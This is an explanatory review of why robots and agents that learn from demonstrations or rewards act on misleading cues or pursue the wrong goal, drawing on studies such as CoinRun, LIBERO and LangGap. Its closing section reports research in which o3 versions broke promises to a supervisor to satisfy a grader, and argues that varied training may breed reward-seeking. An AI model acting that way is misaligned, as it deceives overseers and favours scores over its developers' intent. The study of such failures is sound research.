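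Something similar happens without a planted cue. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues on driving in *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the recordings better than one without it, but scored about half as well on distance driven and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, so their exact ratio means little, but the distance scores and the number of human interventions also show that the policy given the path drove worse.

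### Searching for the inputs that matter

An engineer who suspects that the lamp is misleading the policy can cover it. De Haan and colleagues wanted a method that would work when nobody knows which input is misleading. If a policy has n inputs, each of which may or may not cause the demonstrator's action, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. The researchers write each graph as a list G of n ones and zeros and train a single network for all of them. At each training step, they draw a random G, blank out the inputs marked 0, and train the network to predict the action from the remaining inputs and G. After training, each choice of G gives a policy that relies only on the inputs marked 1.

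The next step is to find the right G, but standard statistical tests on the recordings don't reliably identify it. One such test discards any input that doesn't help predict the action once the previous situation and action are known. It would discard the lamp, but also a pedestrian whose position follows exactly from the previous frame. De Haan and colleagues therefore use one of two kinds of new evidence.

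Researchers can run the candidate policies and record the total reward each one earns. With 30 inputs there are about a billion candidates, far too many to try, so they assume that each input raises or lowers the expected reward by its own fixed amount. They estimate these amounts from the runs so far and favour candidates that should do well. Alternatively, they can find the situations in which the candidates disagree most and ask the demonstrator what to do there. For the car, a frame with a lit lamp and an empty road would be a good one to ask about.

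In MountainCar and Hopper, the researchers found the true causes within tens of episodes by running the candidates. For the games, they first compressed each screen into 30 numbers and then ran 1,000 episodes. The compression alone lowered scores.

| Average score | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed screen without the digit | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Compressed screen with the digit | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
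| With the digit, after the search | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |

The search recovered nearly all of the loss in Pong and about half in Enduro. In UpNDown, it did better than removing the digit, which suggests it also discarded other unhelpful inputs.

Asking the demonstrator questions improved the policy in the two simpler tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, but not in the games. It took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which the learner acts and an expert says what it should do in the situations it reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of answers in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to get similar scores. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their fix only in fairly simple artificial settings. A digit in the corner of a screen is also easier to separate from the rest of the scene than a shadow or a reflection.

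### When the demonstrator knows something the robot does not

The lamp misleads because it is an effect of braking. A cue can also mislead when something the learner cannot see affects both the cue and the action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives an example from airline data. Ticket prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a learner whose data leave out the holidays may conclude that raising prices increases sales. Statisticians call an unseen common cause like this a hidden confounder. Hiding one input from the learner may not help in such cases, because the recordings lack the important information.

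*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an odd result of this. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns from recordings that don't include this knowledge. When the model watches the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. But when the model has to choose for itself and picks box 1 at random, it makes the same inference and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

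The mistake is to treat the model's own choice as evidence of what the expert knew. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box opened, the model should use

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

where do(a) means that the model chose a without knowing θ. If the expert had chosen, P(θ | a) would be 1 for the opened box and 0 for the other. The model may still learn from what it finds inside the box, because that is an effect of its action.

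The same problem can arise when a robot learns to use a saw. Suppose a joiner checks the blade each morning, then feeds boards quickly if it is sharp and slowly if it is dull. A robot that cannot tell whether the blade is sharp happens to feed its first board quickly. If its policy treats that choice as evidence that the blade is sharp, as the joiner's choice would be, it will keep feeding quickly even though nobody checked the blade. An engineer could detect this by starting the robot at each speed on the same blade and seeing whether it keeps that speed. Ortega and colleagues' correction requires knowing which events came before the choice and influenced it. They also note that the problem shrinks when the observations are rich enough to reveal what the expert knew, as a clear view of the blade might.

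Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, use a diagram of causes and effects to decide which inputs an imitator can safely use. They simulate a four-legged robot finding its way through a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In the recordings, the compass reading is associated with the expert's turns partly because of the wind. If the wind changes, an imitator that relies on the compass turns into walls. Their method, called backdoor adjustment, keeps the inputs that block every non-causal connection between the action and the final outcome. In this case, those are the robot's position, joint angles and speeds, but not the compass reading.

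In the larger of two mazes, the expert reached the goal in 56% of runs. The four ordinary methods never did, while the same four with adjusted inputs succeeded in 7% to 59% of runs. With a simulated humanoid in its larger maze, the expert succeeded in only 7% of runs, ordinary cloning in 5%, and the best adjusted methods in 8%, which is too close to show a benefit. The ordinary methods performed about as well as the adjusted ones while the wind stayed as it was in the demonstrations, so trial runs won't reveal the problem unless the hidden conditions change. The adjustment also depends on someone having drawn the right diagram.

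Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, need no diagram of the particular task, but they make assumptions about the noise. In their version of the airline example, the expert sets a profit margin using knowledge of seasons and events that the recordings lack. Fluctuating operating costs, which the expert doesn't know either, then alter the final price. The recorded action is therefore

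aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + εₜ

where π_E is the expert's policy, sₜ the recorded situation, uₜ what only the expert knows, and εₜ the noise from costs. A policy that sees past prices can infer something about the season from them, but it may also learn to predict the noise and copy it.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues assume that the noise at one moment is unrelated to the noise k steps earlier. Records at least k steps old can then provide information about the season but not about the current noise. The method looks for a policy π that satisfies

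E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

where hₜ is the full history and hₜ₋ₖ the part that ends k steps earlier. In words, whatever the old records show, the policy's errors must average out to zero. The method first learns to generate histories that could plausibly follow from the old records, then trains the policy on these instead of the real ones, which breaks the link with the noise.

With 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, this method came closest to the expert in simulated ticket pricing, while ordinary cloning did little better than acting at random. Letting the cloned policy see the history made almost no difference. At k = 20, this method lost most of its advantage over an earlier one that corrects only for the noise, because records that old contain little about the current season. Researchers generally cannot verify k from the data. The method also assumes that the noise simply adds to the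 action, an assumption that Shao and colleagues say often fails in healthcare.

### Copying the last action

A policy can also fail by repeating its previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. This can happen even without the lamp, because two successive images show whether a car is slowing down, and so whether the driver was probably braking a moment ago. In the 100-frame recording, repeating the previous action matches the driver in the same 98 frames as the lamp rule. It also has the same flaw, because a car that starts without braking will never brake.

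The two problems sometimes overlap. The digit that de Haan and colleagues put on the screen showed the previous action, and some researchers use "causal confusion" and "copycat problem" for the same thing. The distinction still matters for repairs, because an engineer can cover a lamp without depriving the robot of information it needs, while hiding the past also removes the memory that many tasks require.

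An engineer can detect copying by checking whether the policy's errors cluster at the moments when the demonstrator changes action, as they do in frames 41 and 51. One fix is to give those moments more weight in training. If each of the two frames counted ten times, the copying rule would score 98 out of 118, or 83%. The policy that brakes for pedestrians but misjudges three ordinary frames would score 115, or 97%, so training would now select it.

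*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* proposes a different fix. It trains one network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and trains the policy to make this difficult while still predicting the next action. The method uses only the recorded demonstrations. It worked well on six simulated control tasks when the policy received measurements such as joint angles, but the improvement was not significant when it received camera images.

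### Misleading cues or too few examples?

More recent experiments suggest that policies with memory often fail for a broader reason. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that require a robot to remember the past. In one, a simulated robot types the password 1112134 on buttons whose positions change each time. Because the first three digits are the same, the robot must remember how many buttons it has pressed.

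The researchers also trained the network to report the number of buttons pressed, which should help if the policy fails because it picks the wrong information out of its history. Instead, the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network's counts became more accurate on new recordings of demonstrators, but when the robot acted for itself, their accuracy fell from 86% without this training to 18% with it.

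Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that the recordings cover too few of the possible histories. Demonstrators rarely fumble, so the recordings contain few histories like those that a clumsy robot produces. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with their length, so no set of recordings can cover them all. The researchers' remedy is to limit the policy's input to the current view and a few important moments, such as a button press. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, picks out those moments. If a robot misses the bowl of sugar twice and then succeeds, the policy receives input that shows one successful scoop, as it would in a demonstration.

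Four tasks on a real two-armed robot gave these success rates:

| Task | Current view only | Full history | Selected moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11% | 0% | 33% |
| Serve two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| Swap a mug | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| Rebuild a stack of puzzle pieces | 7% | 21% | 56% |

With the full history, the robot sometimes moved its empty gripper to the bowl and made the motion of dropping marshmallows, as though replaying a demonstration. The full-history policy at first got worse when the researchers added demonstrations of the mug task, but with enough of them it matched the policy that used selected moments. This supports the coverage explanation, though for only one task.

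Misleading cues and poor coverage are partly the same problem, because a cue can mislead a policy only where the recordings contain too few cases that separate it from the real reason. More recordings of the same kind may not supply these cases, since the lamp comes on when the driver brakes in every ordinary drive. Training methods also matter. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that policies with memory did much better when they had to predict the next 50 actions instead of the next 10. A policy that repeats its last action will predict 50 actions poorly if the demonstrator changes what he is doing partway through.

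### Cubes, lookalikes and a white background

Even a policy with no memory can act on the wrong cues in a scene. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, a simulated robot learned to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six irrelevant cubes were on the table in every demonstration. The policy was an Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a widely used design that predicts several actions at a time. It succeeded in 89% of trials with the extra cubes but only 23% without them, although removing them should have made the task no harder.

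Chen and colleagues added de Haan's search to ACT, choosing among 153,600 image features according to how well the robot did in trial runs. The resulting policy, Causal-ACT, succeeded in 82% of trials without the extra cubes, compared with 48% when features were selected at random. Training ordinary ACT on scenes with a varying number of extra cubes did slightly better, at 91%, but required new demonstrations and a good guess about what would change.

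The original failure may not have been causal confusion. The six cubes never moved or changed colour during training, so they gave no information about which action came next. The policy may have used them as landmarks to locate the red cube, or it may have performed badly on any unfamiliar image.

The misleading cue was clearer in an experiment on a real robot arm reported in Agia (2026), *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. The robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but most of the horizontal pulls were against a white background. In tests with a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and that book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 trials.

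Agia repaired the policy by removing the most harmful demonstrations and training it again. The method records 25 runs of the trained policy, marks each as a success or a failure, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the outcomes. The most harmful demonstrations here were mainly horizontal pulls against white. When the policy was trained without them, success rose to 84%. A rival method, which compared successful and failed runs directly, wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause of failure because it was there when the robot failed. Agia's method can rebalance the data only if the data includes some exceptions, such as a vertical pull against white.

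A policy can fail because it has lost its skill or because it is applying that skill to the wrong object. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, separated these causes by measuring each stage of a pick-and-place task. They trained ACT on 100 demonstrations without clutter, and it succeeded in nearly every uncluttered trial. With three other objects of the same colour on the table, it selected the right one only 39% of the time. When it did, it lifted the object in 94% of cases and then placed it correctly in 96%. With two extra containers of the same shape as the target container instead, it nearly always picked up the right object but put it in the right container only 34% of the time.

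The policy seems to have identified the object mainly by colour and the container mainly by shape. Either feature was enough to find the right item in the clean demonstrations, so they again left the correct cue underdetermined. Adding lookalikes made it possible to tell which feature the policy was using. With other objects and containers, the policy might rely on different features.

Pasting images of other objects into the recorded demonstrations raised success among mixed lookalikes from 40% to 100% when the container stayed in one place, and from 14% to 64% when it moved. With a moving container, success rose to 89% when the researchers also trained the policy's attention on the relevant item and gave it a picture of the target object or container. On a real arm, the original policy failed all 40 trials with lookalikes, while the improved one succeeded in 25. The policy trained only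 with pasted objects was almost unaffected by clutter, but this was not enough because it had also kept less information about where the container was.

Large-scale pretraining may not remove the problem. Chavan and colleagues also trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model, to handle medical instruments using images that highlighted the right destination. When they removed the highlight, the robot chose the right destination in only 5 of 10 trials, although the state of the instrument still showed where it should go. The other steps were unaffected, so the failure again lay in choosing the destination. Ten trials are too few for a precise estimate of the success rate.

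### What the repairs need

Several of these methods use no new demonstrations, but most need something else.

| Repair | Trial runs of the robot | Human input or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the cue | None | Someone must know which cue it is |
| Search the inputs by reward | Tens to 1,000 episodes in de Haan's tests | A score for each run |
| Ask the demonstrator | Some, to find useful questions | Answers about new situations |
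| Keep only inputs that a causal diagram allows | None for cloning, many for the strongest methods | A correct diagram |
| Use old records to remove noise | None | Noise that adds to the action and dies out within a known time |
| Hide the previous action from the policy | None | The previous action must be the misleading cue |
| Select key moments from the history | None for training | A description of which moments matter |
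| Remove harmful demonstrations | 25 in the bookshelf test | A verdict on each run |
| Paste in other objects | None | Knowledge of which objects matter |

The methods that avoid trial runs replace the missing evidence with an assumption. That can be reasonable. An engineer who knows what a brake lamp does can cover it in a minute, and testing a robot's candidate policies on a running table saw would be dangerous. But a wrong assumption can pass every check on the recordings. In the compass example, the error appeared only when the wind changed.

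A single demonstration makes most of these repairs harder. Removing harmful demonstrations is impossible when there is only one, and the noise method used 40 long recordings. The search over inputs can still start from one recording, but the network must learn from that recording what to do with each candidate set of inputs. In the braking example, only frame 41 shows how to start braking. If the policy doesn't recognize the pedestrian correctly in that frame, it can't learn when to brake, whichever inputs it uses.

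## How can a learner become skilled and still pursue the wrong goal?

A robot that acts on a misleading cue may fail, like the car that never starts to brake. It may also skilfully complete the wrong task. Suppose every board that a joiner cuts has a pencil line 8 centimetres from the edge. The joiner means to cut along the line, but a newcomer watching him could think that boards should be 8 centimetres wide. The newcomer practises until his cuts are clean. When he gets a board with the line at 12 centimetres, he still cuts a clean strip 8 centimetres wide.

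Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a learner in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from incompetence, because the newcomer handles the saw well, and from a badly specified reward. If the shop paid for every board regardless of width, a newcomer who cut carelessly to earn more would be doing what the shop paid for. Here the shop pays only for boards cut along the line, so the newcomer earns nothing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction for machines. An agent (a program that chooses actions) that exploits a bad reward scores well on that reward, while one with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it.

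### The coin at the end of the level

The original experiments used reinforcement learning, in which agents try actions and receive rewards, rather than demonstrations. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that varied in layout but always had the coin at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

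"Move right" and "go to the wall" both fit that behaviour. To separate them, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going in all 114 runs in which it got that far. But the part of the program that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them.

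In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it usually went to the gem (89% of 102 runs). The agent has the wrong goal if the engineer wanted lines rather than yellow things, but nothing in its training indicated which the engineer wanted.

Inferring a machine's goal from its movements is as uncertain as inferring the joiner's, so Langosco and colleagues' formal definition does not require anyone to name the goal. It asks whether the path τ that the agent took looks like the pursuit of some goal. They compare two probabilities:

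p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first probability averages over possible rewards R an agent might be pursuing, and the second over arbitrary policies d, with η as the prior weight given to each. If the first probability is larger and the agent earns little reward, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for an agent that headed for the goal's old position, and 7% for one that got stuck when it started from a new place. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

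In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the problem for any learning system, not only for reinforcement learning. They also require that the system can do the intended task in the new situation, or could easily be adapted to do it, because otherwise its failure is one of ability. They assume only that the system's behaviour is consistent with a goal, not that the system represents one internally.

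### Why demonstrations leave the same doubt

Neither reinforcement learning nor inverse reinforcement learning can tell two goals apart from training alone if the goals agree in every training situation. In the CoinRun training levels, an agent would have earned the same points by pursuing "reach the coin" or "reach the end", and a person demonstrating either goal would have made the same moves. Langosco and colleagues compare this to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability, which is ambiguity that another environment could resolve. An agent that learns by trial and error can run its own experiments, but no experiment in those levels could have distinguished the two goals.

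One of Shah and colleagues' cases used no reinforcement learning and comes close to learning from demonstrations. They prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten example dialogues in which a person wanted the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but for 6 + 2 it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The ten examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question, then answer". Gopher made the mistake even though the prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known.

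### Following a partner who is wrong

Another of Shah and colleagues' cases involves learning by watching. An agent moved around a simulated world with obstacles and coloured spheres. It earned rewards for visiting the spheres in the right order and penalties for wrong visits, and the order changed between episodes. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and it could disappear partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone. This was efficient, because the agent usually got the order right on its first try.

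Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and collected one penalty after another, scoring far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its input included the rewards it was receiving, so it had the information it needed to stop. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it became incompetent, getting stuck and doing nothing coherent. An incompetent agent would have scored about zero, but the agent that followed the wrong partner used its skill at getting around obstacles to collect large penalties.

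The reward was correct throughout. The agent received it only for visiting the right sphere next, never for following. But the partners in training were always right, so following them also took the agent to the right spheres. Shah and colleagues found this case in an existing system rather than designing one to fail. The original paper on the agent, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that the agent repeated a wrong route even after the partner had left. The experiments did not settle whether the agent remembered a path through space or an order of spheres. The paper suggests testing this by moving the spheres at the moment the partner disappears.

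An apprentice who has worked only with a careful crew could have the same problem. Copying the crew and working safely call for the same actions until he joins a careless crew. But he also has other sources of information, such as a teacher's warning or a story about an injury. The agent had penalties to learn from, but in training it never had a reason to act on them instead of following its partner.

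### How many exceptions does a learner need?

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly, instead of at the end, in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a different game, though, Shah and colleagues found that some contrary evidence was not enough. Their agent earned points only for apples but could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, and later kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, solved the problem.

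*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. It calls the substitute goal a proxy goal. A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still score more than some amount C below the best possible on the true goal, where scores run from 0 to 1. In all other levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly also achieves the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share after deployment.

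Ordinary training is meant to find a policy with the highest average score, but in practice it stops at one that scores slightly lower, say within ε of the highest. The first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, some policy scores within ε of the highest in training but pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, where it scores more than βC below the best possible.

A mouse that should find cheese in a maze may instead learn to go to the top left corner. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, always going to the corner lowers the mouse's average score by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best score may therefore stop with this policy. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes after deployment and the mouse loses 0.8 in each of them, its average loss is 0.72. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that it will, because it does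 not describe which of the acceptable policies a training method tends to find.

The proposed remedy is to minimize the worst regret instead of maximizing the average score. Regret is the gap between the best possible score in a level θ and the score that the policy π gets there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected score, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the best result on this measure is also within ε of the best possible score after deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This is because the agent can see which level it is in, so an ideal policy would have no regret in any of them. A policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε in its worst level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. The corner-seeking mouse fails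 this test because it has a regret of 0.8 in some mazes, however rare those mazes are.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of simulated maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also included the extremes of none and all.

| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
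| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The regret-based methods usually worked even when exceptions were rarer. With the cheese usually in the corner, all of them worked when exceptions made up 1% of levels, and some worked at lower shares. The strongest combination worked in all three mazes at every share above zero. Its adversary kept a stock of high-regret levels, made small random changes to them, and used the exact best score for each level, which the researchers computed separately.

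Engineers often don't know the best possible score. When the same adversary had to estimate that score from the best one achieved so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. Distinguishing levels there had few chests, so the agent seldom got a high score by chance. The estimate was therefore too low, and levels the agent was failing seemed to leave little room for improvement. The methods also failed when training contained no distinguishing levels, unless the random changes could create some.

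An agent can also end up with the wrong goal if training stops too early. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that trained with the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. Even with so many exceptions, the agent first learned to head for the top left region and only later learned to go straight to the cheese.

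The absolute number of successes on rare cases may matter more than their share. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles by having them make groups of attempts and rewarding the successful ones. When the right action was rare, the model in each training run learned it everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether it did was the expected number of groups in which that action succeeded, and about 35 such groups gave it an even chance. If one group in 10,000 contains such a success, an even chance would require about 350,000 groups. The models were small and the puzzles artificial, so the threshold of 35 may not carry over to robots.

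All these remedies assume that the reward is correct in the unusual cases and that the agent can practise on them. A newcomer who learns from demonstrations has no score to check. His equivalent of a distinguishing level is seeing the joiner cut a board with the line somewhere else. One such cut would correct his mistake, but he and the joiner may both fail to realise that he needs to see it.

### A robot that does the usual job

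Robots that learn from demonstrations can also become skilled at the wrong task. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Researchers often test such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects or opens drawers. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tested π0.5, a leading model of this kind, on 40 original LIBERO tasks. They then left each scene unchanged but gave a different instruction, such as to put the bowl on the stove instead of on the plate. They checked that every new task was physically possible and ran each task 20 times.

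| Instruction | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 93.8% |
| All changed instructions | 59 | 21.4% |
| Different object | 38 | 29.3% |
| Different destination | 13 | 0% |
| Same kind of object in another place | 5 | 11.0% |
| Drawer action | 3 | 31.7% |

The robot failed in all 260 episodes in which only the object's destination changed, even though it still had to pick up the same object in the same way.

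LIBERO's design helps explain this. The benchmark typically has one task per scene, so a policy can predict the demonstrator's movements from the picture alone. Behavioural cloning penalizes wrong predictions, and using the instruction as well would not reduce that penalty. Training therefore does not teach the policy to depend on the instruction. "Do what the instruction says" and "do what people do in this scene" fit the demonstrations equally well. If each scene had four tasks, a policy that ignored the instruction could succeed at most a quarter of the time, so training would favour one that used it.

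The ordinary LIBERO test cannot detect the problem, because it repeats the training tasks with tiny changes in the objects' positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes. Given a string of random letters instead of an instruction, a robot made nearly the same movements as before. It also closed its gripper on the empty spot where a bottle of salad dressing had stood, and when a can of soup replaced the bottle, it picked up the soup. Some models' success rates fell from above 90% on the original tests to zero. Rewording an instruction lowered success rates less, but this is weak evidence of understanding, because a policy that ignores instructions will also ignore the rewording.

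This could be a wrong goal or a lack of ability. Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 further on 56 demonstrations of one new task, and its success rate on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%. This suggests the robot was already close to having the necessary skill, which fits Shah and colleagues' definition. But Hou and Zhao think it memorized the new task, and further experiments support them. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new ones from 0% to 28%, but adding the other original tasks to the training reduced this to 4%. Training on 16 new tasks alone lowered average success on them from 26.2% to 6.2%.

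Hou and Zhao conclude that current models struggle to learn from varied instructions. Their evidence is limited because they ran only 5 or 10 episodes per task in these experiments and adapted the model on a single graphics card, changing few of the model's parameters. Larger training runs might do better. Still, the results indicate that adding a few varied tasks to a large set of one-task scenes isn't enough.

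### Following the instruction to the wrong place

A robot can also respond to the instruction and still do the wrong thing. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested six models on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. To find out whether the scene or the instruction determined the destination, they asked for a different object in a familiar scene. Three models moved the gripper to where the scene's original task would have taken it. π0.5 and two related models usually moved it to where the newly requested object had been in training, even though the object was no longer there.

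A robot that goes to the requested object's old position has used the instruction, but a test that records only complete success counts the attempt as a failure. Some of the LangGap failures that Hou and Zhao attribute to ignored language may therefore have come from an overlearned link between an object's name and its old position.

In the demonstrations, finding the object and remembering where it usually stood led to the same movement, so they could not show which the model had learned. Zhang and colleagues found that it had learned both. They measured how strongly π0.5 linked the name of an object to different parts of the image, and when they moved an object, the link generally moved with it. The instruction could affect the movements through the image or directly, and they blocked these routes one at a time. In 200 episodes with moved objects, the unmodified model reached the right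 object 29 times. It never did so when they blocked the route through the image, but it succeeded 64 times when they blocked the direct route. In the original scenes, the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route, so that route had contributed almost nothing useful there.

Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct route raised complete success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% in one group of tasks, with no further training. Success on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The adjustment did not help with some objects, such as a bottle of barbecue sauce, because the model had not linked the object's name well to its image. Two robots that reach for the same wrong spot may therefore need different fixes.

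### Do reasoning models do better?

The newest robot models follow new instructions much better. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general model that reasons in words before each movement. They used reinforcement learning on LIBERO, without demonstrations, and rewarded the model only when it completed the task. They compared it with π0.5, which learned from demonstrations of the same tasks.

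| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Same task with objects swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |

The π0.5 figures come from earlier publications, and the 0.75% is probably too low. Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 themselves on three of the four groups of new tasks and got 29.6%. Even if it failed every task in the fourth group, its average over all four would be about 22%. The reasoning model therefore probably scores two or three times as high as π0.5, which is still a large improvement but much smaller than the seventy-fold difference in the table.

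Reasoning may not be the only cause. The two models also differ in size, in what they learned before robot training, and in whether they learned from demonstrations or rewards. Tang and colleagues suggest that their model kept its original ability to read instructions and learned to act on it. This is plausible because the model could already read instructions before it trained on the same LIBERO tasks as π0.5, and those tasks gave it little reason to read them. Reasoning clearly matters for the movements, since the model's success on the original tasks fell from 74.4% to 21.9% when it reasoned less before each move, but this comparison does not cover new instructions.

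However, the reasoning model is less reliable on familiar tasks and takes about four seconds to decide on each move, even on very fast hardware. A factory that repeats one task all day may prefer π0.5, while a workshop where the foreman sometimes wants the board cut differently has more reason to choose the reasoning model.

### Does more varied training cure the problem?

Variety in training helps when it separates the intended goal from the substitute. Moving the coin in CoinRun did this, but changing only the colour of the walls would not have. Langosco and colleagues' training levels already varied in many ways, and the agent still learned to run right. An engineer has to know or guess which feature needs to vary. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to book Alice's meetings with friends. She always met them in restaurants, so it may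 have learned to book restaurants rather than the places she prefers. Few engineers would have thought to include pandemic conditions in the training data.

Another substitute goal is much harder to remove by adding variety. A model could learn to do whatever earns reward from the grader, the process that scores its work. This strategy succeeds in every training environment, including the unusual ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls it reward-seeking. If the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows their intentions. The two behave differently when the grader is wrong, but then training rewards the reward-seeking model. Regret-based training has the same limitation because it relies on the reward being correct in the cases that matter.

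Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3, a language model trained partly by reinforcement learning. They took versions from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They then further trained two copies of each version on invented documents, to teach one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the other that it rewarded honesty. Finally, they tested whether each copy would keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish a task.

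| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader seemed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents also stated that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader favored, so the later version followed the grader over its developers. This method has an advantage over telling the model what the grader favors, which a model may recognize as a test. The trend also appeared in coding tasks, although its strength varied by task.

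This kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a simplified mathematical model of training, that variety itself may encourage reward-seeking. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start.

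A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment by using either a habit that works only there or a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. Each habit starts out 1,000 times as likely as the general strategy. Training lasts 100 rounds, and each round multiplies the weight of whatever succeeded by e^0.1, or about 1.1. With one environment, both options grow equally, so the habit stays 1,000 times as likely. With ten environments, each habit is strengthened in only 10 rounds, while the general strategy is strengthened in all 100. The general strategy gains a factor of e^9, or about 8,100, on each habit and ends up about eight times as likely. The calculation assumes that practice in one environment fully strengthens the general strategy in all the others, which real training may not do.

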